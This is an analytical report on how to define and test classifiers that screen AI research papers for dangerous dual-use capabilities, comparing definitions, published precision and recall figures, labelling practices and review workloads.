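If a positive is defined as AI research that would materially advance a dangerous capability, testers still have to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how large an advance has to be. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system, noted that dual-use AI capabilities had no standard definition and used a description from a 2023 US executive order. The order's examples included making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

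Another source is AI developers' safety frameworks, the company policies that specify which capabilities call for extra safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks have converged on CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of human control over AI. The list in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes psychological manipulation and AI research and development. Including AI research and development could greatly enlarge the target class, because any paper on training models more efficiently might count.

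A screen has to judge papers using frameworks that were written for models. In an older version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reached the highest level if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Testers can check this by running the model. A paper may describe only one part of what such a model would need, so reviewers would have to predict how much that part contributes.

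*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) gives a narrower list for models that work with biological data. It matches each of the nine DURC effects and four PEPP categories in the 2024 US policy with AI capabilities that could help bring it about. The paper recommends assessing capabilities, starting with those that could lead to pandemics, instead of checking for listed pathogens, because a list cannot account for new technology. Some entries are laboratory methods for producing training data, so a paper that uses no AI could count as a positive.

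Proposals to restrict AI research by international agreement define danger more broadly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Article VIII of an earlier MIRI draft divides research on AI algorithms and hardware into controlled and banned work, and forbids publishing the banned kind. The later version adds a list of explicitly allowed research. Under rules like these, a paper could be a positive even if every application its authors mention is harmless.

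In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a questionnaire for assessing research projects, one similarly broad criterion is whether the work improves general abilities such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning or planning. Most machine-learning papers would meet this criterion, so it could define a rare class only if it also required an advance of some minimum size.

### Three invented abstracts

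These invented examples show how far the definitions disagree:

- Abstract A: "We present a training method that reaches the same scores on standard language tests with half the computing power."
- Abstract B: "We train a small model to predict which future virus variants current vaccines will protect against less well, so that manufacturers can update vaccines sooner."
- Abstract C: "Our AI agent finds security flaws in open-source software and proposes repairs. It finds 40% more flaws than earlier tools."

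| Abstract | Developers' frameworks | Biological list | MIRI proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheaper training | Only if AI research is on the list | No | Probably yes |
| B: vaccine updates | Only if it would substantially help someone make a weapon | Yes | Probably no |
| C: software flaws | Probably yes | No | Probably no, unless the method is general |

On a strict reading, each definition selects a different abstract. A screen that flagged all three would have a precision of 33% under each definition, but 100% if a paper only had to meet at least one. Its developers could label each paper under every definition and report results for each one separately, which would avoid arguments over a single class.

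The criteria also need a rule for research that tests models for dangerous capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus* says rival developers could share some of this work, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive. Two abstracts about the same test might therefore need different labels.

Whether a paper contributes materially depends on when it appeared. Pannu and colleagues argue that an assessment of a model should consider what it adds to existing tools such as search engines. A paper would similarly be compared with what was public on the day it appeared. A method that was a large advance in 2023 may be routine by 2026, so a label without a date could cause errors in a classifier trained on it.

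### How the AI literature differs from biology

AI papers have no equivalent of MeSH headings, which at least name the organism studied. The AI categories on arXiv mostly identify a research community. Authors choose broad categories for their own papers, and editors review the choices. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) treats six of the 39 computer science categories as AI: artificial intelligence, language, vision, machine learning, robotics and multiagent systems. The artificial intelligence category is meant to exclude papers that fit the other five, and more than half of its papers are cross-posts from other categories.

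CSET, the group behind the Georgetown screen, runs a data project called the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which has built a partial substitute. ETO's software compares each article with Wikipedia pages on 281 research fields and, within nine of those fields, on hundreds of narrower topics. ETO's *Documentation* describes the results as reliable in aggregate but occasionally questionable for single articles. That is good enough for counting research by field, but a screen has to judge single articles.

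Vocabulary also changes quickly. Dunham and colleagues wrote a list of 100 search terms in 2019 and tested it on papers from 2010 to 2019. It performed best on papers from 2019, with an F1 of 0.61, and steadily worse on earlier years. A screen for dangerous research has a harder job because it must work on future papers, including those that use terms not yet coined. The test measured change over years, but terms for new AI methods can spread within months. Familiar words can also be ambiguous. "Alignment" can mean matching up two images or making an AI system follow human values.

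In biology, the name of an organism narrows the possible uses of the research, whereas a general AI method can improve performance on both harmless and harmful tasks. The abstract of an AI paper may report only test scores. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* that AI papers also rarely discuss possible negative consequences.

Some important work never becomes a paper. Company teams sometimes publish results as blog posts or release code instead. ETO's collection holds more than 280 million articles, but it leaves out unpublished military and commercial research and has incomplete coverage of Chinese journals. Its coverage of the most recent two years may also be incomplete, which is a serious gap for a screen meant to catch new methods. Even papers that companies publish are easy to miss. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* searched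 arXiv titles for keywords and checked the companies' websites, but readers then pointed out papers that both searches had missed.

These gaps limit how much of the world's dangerous research a screen can find:

recall over all research = share of positives in the collection × recall within the collection

If 70% of positives appear in the collection and the screen finds 80% of those, it finds 56% of all positives. A better classifier could raise that to 70% at most. Estimating the 70% would require information from outside the literature, such as audits inside companies, so a test on papers can measure only the 80%.

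### How well classifiers find AI and AI-safety papers

Finding AI papers is much easier than finding dangerous ones, and there are far more labelled examples, so the results give a rough idea of the best performance we could expect from a danger screen. Dunham and colleagues compared several methods, using arXiv's categories as the correct answers. ETO later built a classifier for AI-safety papers.

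| Method | Target | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 search terms | AI papers | 76% | 43% |
| 797 weighted search terms | AI papers | 74% | 49% |
| SciBERT, a BERT model for scientific text | AI papers | 83% | 85% |
| SciBERT | Machine-learning papers only | 79% | 47% |
| ETO's weakly supervised classifier | AI-safety papers | 73% | 80% |

The list of 797 terms came from the publisher Elsevier, whose outside experts could not agree on a set of keywords for AI. Using almost eight times as many terms barely improved recall, but a model that used the whole title and abstract nearly doubled it. CSET's later *Identifying AI Research* also favoured a model trained on arXiv labels for English text, but recommended keyword search for Chinese text. Recall on Chinese-language papers may therefore be lower.

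About 10% of the arXiv papers belonged to the AI categories. At that base rate, SciBERT's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 2%. If positives made up 0.05% of papers, the same error rates would give a precision of 2%. Most of the other papers were in physics and mathematics, which are easy to tell from AI, whereas a danger screen would have to separate dangerous AI papers from other AI papers.

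ETO's safety classifier is a closer comparison. Staff labelled 2,806 articles, and the developers then wrote 83 labelling rules, most matching words or dates. They trained the final model on the rules' combined output, much as the Georgetown team did for pathogens. The published scores imply that about 31% of the articles in the validation set were positives, and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the negatives. Many of the negatives came from safety-related sources, so they were probably harder to reject than a typical AI paper.

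The labels were also uncertain. Two people independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed on 75%. If about 31% of those were positives too, chance alone would produce 57% agreement, and the chance-corrected figure would be only about 0.42. ETO's *How we define AI safety* acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree about the boundary and advises readers to treat its counts as estimates. The split votes on virus papers suggest that danger is no easier to recognise than safety relevance.

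Newer classifiers use language models directly. To check theirs, Silva and Oduro ran a second model from a different developer on samples of the same papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper for the second stage 98% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.89 on that question and 0.46 on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of the paper. These figures compare one model with another, so they don't measure precision or recall. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to classify papers from three large conferences, describes the boundary between AI safety and neighbouring subjects such as fairness as fuzzy. The boundary of dangerous capability research is unlikely to be any sharper.

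### Following papers to surveillance and military uses

Another approach is to look at how people later used a paper. Kalluri and colleagues linked more than 19,000 computer-vision papers to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They counted a patent as surveillance-related if it contained at least one word from a list of indicators. Among papers with at least one citing patent, the share cited by a surveillance-related patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

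The researchers also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. In the published version, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, according to Nature Asia. This was often obscured by the wording, for instance by calling people "objects". A classifier that relied on stated purposes would miss such papers, but citations could reveal uses that the papers didn't mention.

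These percentages do not measure a classifier's precision or recall. A patent can cite a paper as background without using its method, and an indicator word can appear in passing. Patents also come too late to help a journal decide about a new manuscript, though they could help an analyst label older papers. Surveillance is also a common use of computer vision, whereas a danger screen looks for something rare. An earlier CSET project, *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, used language processing to identify the research tasks described in the papers themselves.

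Information about funders is even less direct. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) examined 469 companies and institutes that had sponsored computer-vision conferences and found that 44% had military or surveillance ties. They studied sponsors partly because there is often too little public data to trace a technology to a particular product. But a company's ties are weak evidence about any one paper, and a classifier that used them might flag harmless work from a defence firm and pass dangerous work from a university.

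### Ethics questions at conferences

Machine-learning conferences collect some information about misuse from authors and reviewers. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reproduces a checklist that includes a question on whether authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer "N/A" if their paper poses no such risk.

Such answers are easy to collect but make weak labels, because authors who have not noticed a risk will answer "N/A". The same problem probably kept journals' dual-use counts low. The question also concerns released models and datasets, so a researcher submitting a general training method could honestly say it does not apply. An organiser could measure the precision and recall of these answers by having specialists review a random sample of submissions, including those marked "N/A". As with journals, the number of papers flagged for ethics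 review would not be enough to measure either.

Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggested a category for AI modelled on dual-use research of concern (DURC), with each reviewer scoring relevant risks from 0 to 5 by likelihood. The institute doubted that stricter standards for every paper would be realistic, given the number published. A screen could help by selecting which papers get the extra review.

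### Written criteria and expert labels

The organisers of a test should start by fixing the criteria, before they see any scores. ETO's definition of AI safety is a useful model for the format. It consists of one sentence, an explanation of each important term, and lists of topics that normally do or don't qualify. It also covers awkward cases. For example, an otherwise irrelevant paper doesn't qualify just because it includes a short impact statement.

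For a danger screen, reviewers could answer three questions about each paper and record the answers separately:

- Which capability on the agreed list could it advance?
- Does it provide something that others could use, such as a method, data or code?
- Does that go materially beyond what was public on the publication date?

ETO's labellers assume that an article does not qualify if its subject or relevance is unclear. That rule would need to change for a danger screen, because a vague abstract may belong to a dangerous paper that the screen is likely to miss. Labelling such papers harmless would remove them from the count of missed positives and make recall look too high. Reviewers should be able to answer "cannot tell" and pass the paper to someone who can read the full text and any code.

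At least two specialists should label each test paper independently, without seeing the screen's score, and a third should settle disagreements. Few people know enough about biology, computer security and AI training to judge all three, so the organisers would have to match each paper to reviewers who know its subject. They should publish the rate of agreement between reviewers separately for each capability, because an average could hide very low agreement on one of them.

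Silva and Oduro used a method that required less labelling. One of them labelled only the 131 cases where the two models disagreed, and agreed with the original model in 96 of them. This shows which model did better on disputed papers, but it misses errors that both models made, which are likely when both read the same bland abstract.

### Choosing the papers for training and testing

Developers would have to collect training examples from specialists' recommendations, citations and earlier reviews, and keep them separate from the test papers. They would need to draw the test papers from the whole collection, including papers that a category or keyword filter would reject, and stratify the sample by score.

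The test papers should also be newer than the training papers. Developers might train the classifier on papers up to the end of 2024, choose a threshold using papers from 2025, and run the final test once on papers from 2026. If they mixed the years at random, the classifier could learn a new term from one 2026 paper and recognise it in another, which would not be possible in real use.

A language model's training data may include a test paper and later articles about how important or alarming it was, so the score the model gives the paper could reflect hindsight. Test papers should therefore postdate the model's training data. Human reviewers can't forget what happened after publication, but they can work from a dated summary of what was public at the time.

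### Comparing features and rewording abstracts

Developers should compare four kinds of information on the same papers: arXiv categories, words, citations and language-model ratings. They can test each kind alone, then add them one at a time to see which finds positives that the others miss. If the screen is meant for new papers, citation features should use only the references in the paper itself, because later citations will not exist when the paper is screened.

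For language models, the form of the input text is also worth testing. ETO's classifier for papers on large language models and computer chips has a model summarise each title and abstract in one sentence, then classify the summary. This works for identifying a subject, but one sentence may leave out the detail that makes a method dangerous. The test should compare this method with a model that rates the complete abstract and another that reads the full paper.

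Each method should flag the same number of papers, say 1,000, so that none appears better just because it flagged more. Small differences will still be hard to interpret. Suppose one method finds 40 of 50 positives and another finds 36, with eight found only by the first and four only by the second. Two equally good methods that disagreed on 12 positives would show a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. Choosing between them would take several years of data or a much larger difference.

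Rewording abstracts tests whether a screen depends on particular terms. Editors could rewrite the abstracts of known positives in plainer or vaguer language, without changing the research described, and add alarming words to harmless abstracts. Specialists would then confirm that the correct labels had not changed. If a screen flagged 40 of 50 original positives but only 28 of the reworded versions, its recall would drop from 80% to 56%, and the original figure would apply only to papers that use the expected wording.

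Disguised wording in abstracts matters more once authors know about the screen, because a flag could delay their work. The organisers should publish how much the wording reduces recall but withhold the wording itself. Reading the full paper might reduce the problem, since a method is harder to disguise than an abstract. Another option is to check research before anyone writes the abstract. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a module that checks an AI research agent's experiment plans and paper drafts for hazardous details, and carries warnings from earlier stages forward. The module works only for research done inside that system.

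### A worked case with 100,000 papers a year

Suppose a screen covers 100,000 AI papers a year, of which 50 are positives. It has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 1%:

- positives found: 0.80 × 50 = 40
- positives missed: 10
- false alarms: 0.01 × 99,950, or about 1,000
- precision: 40 / 1,040, or about 0.04

Reviewers would find one positive for every 26 flagged papers they read. At five minutes per paper, a first look would take 87 hours a year. At an hour per paper, it would take 1,040 hours, more than half a working year for one specialist, and a second independent reader would double that. One or two people could manage this workload.

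The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The next table keeps recall at 0.80 and includes the approximate rates implied by the two classifiers of AI literature:

| False-positive rate | Papers flagged | Precision | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 140 | 29% | 12 |
| 1% | 1,040 | 3.8% | 87 |
| 2% (SciBERT on AI papers) | 2,039 | 2.0% | 170 |
| 13% (ETO on AI-safety papers) | 13,034 | 0.3% | 1,086 |

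Neither classifier achieved a false-alarm rate as low as 1%, even though their subjects are probably easier to recognise than dangerous AI research. That rate could still be achieved, because both developers balanced precision against recall at a much higher base rate, and a stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. It would also have lowered recall, so a claim of 0.80 recall with a 1% false-alarm rate needs evidence from a test on AI papers.

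Testing the screen's recall would take far more work than using the screen. Suppose reviewers read all 1,040 flagged papers and the 5,000 with the next-highest scores, and find seven of the ten missed positives among the latter. To show with 95% confidence that the remaining 93,960 papers contain no more than ten positives, they would have to read about 22,400 of them at random without finding one. The whole test would take about 2,370 hours, or 1.3 working years, and would establish only that recall was at least 70%. Since three positives remain among the unread papers, there is also a 56% chance that the random sample would include at least one, in which case the test would not establish 70% recall.

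With the original error rates, precision would be 0.4% under a narrow definition with five positives a year and 29% under a broad one with 500. The developers should therefore report the definition, the estimated number of positives and the hours of review along with precision and recall, with an interval for each estimate.
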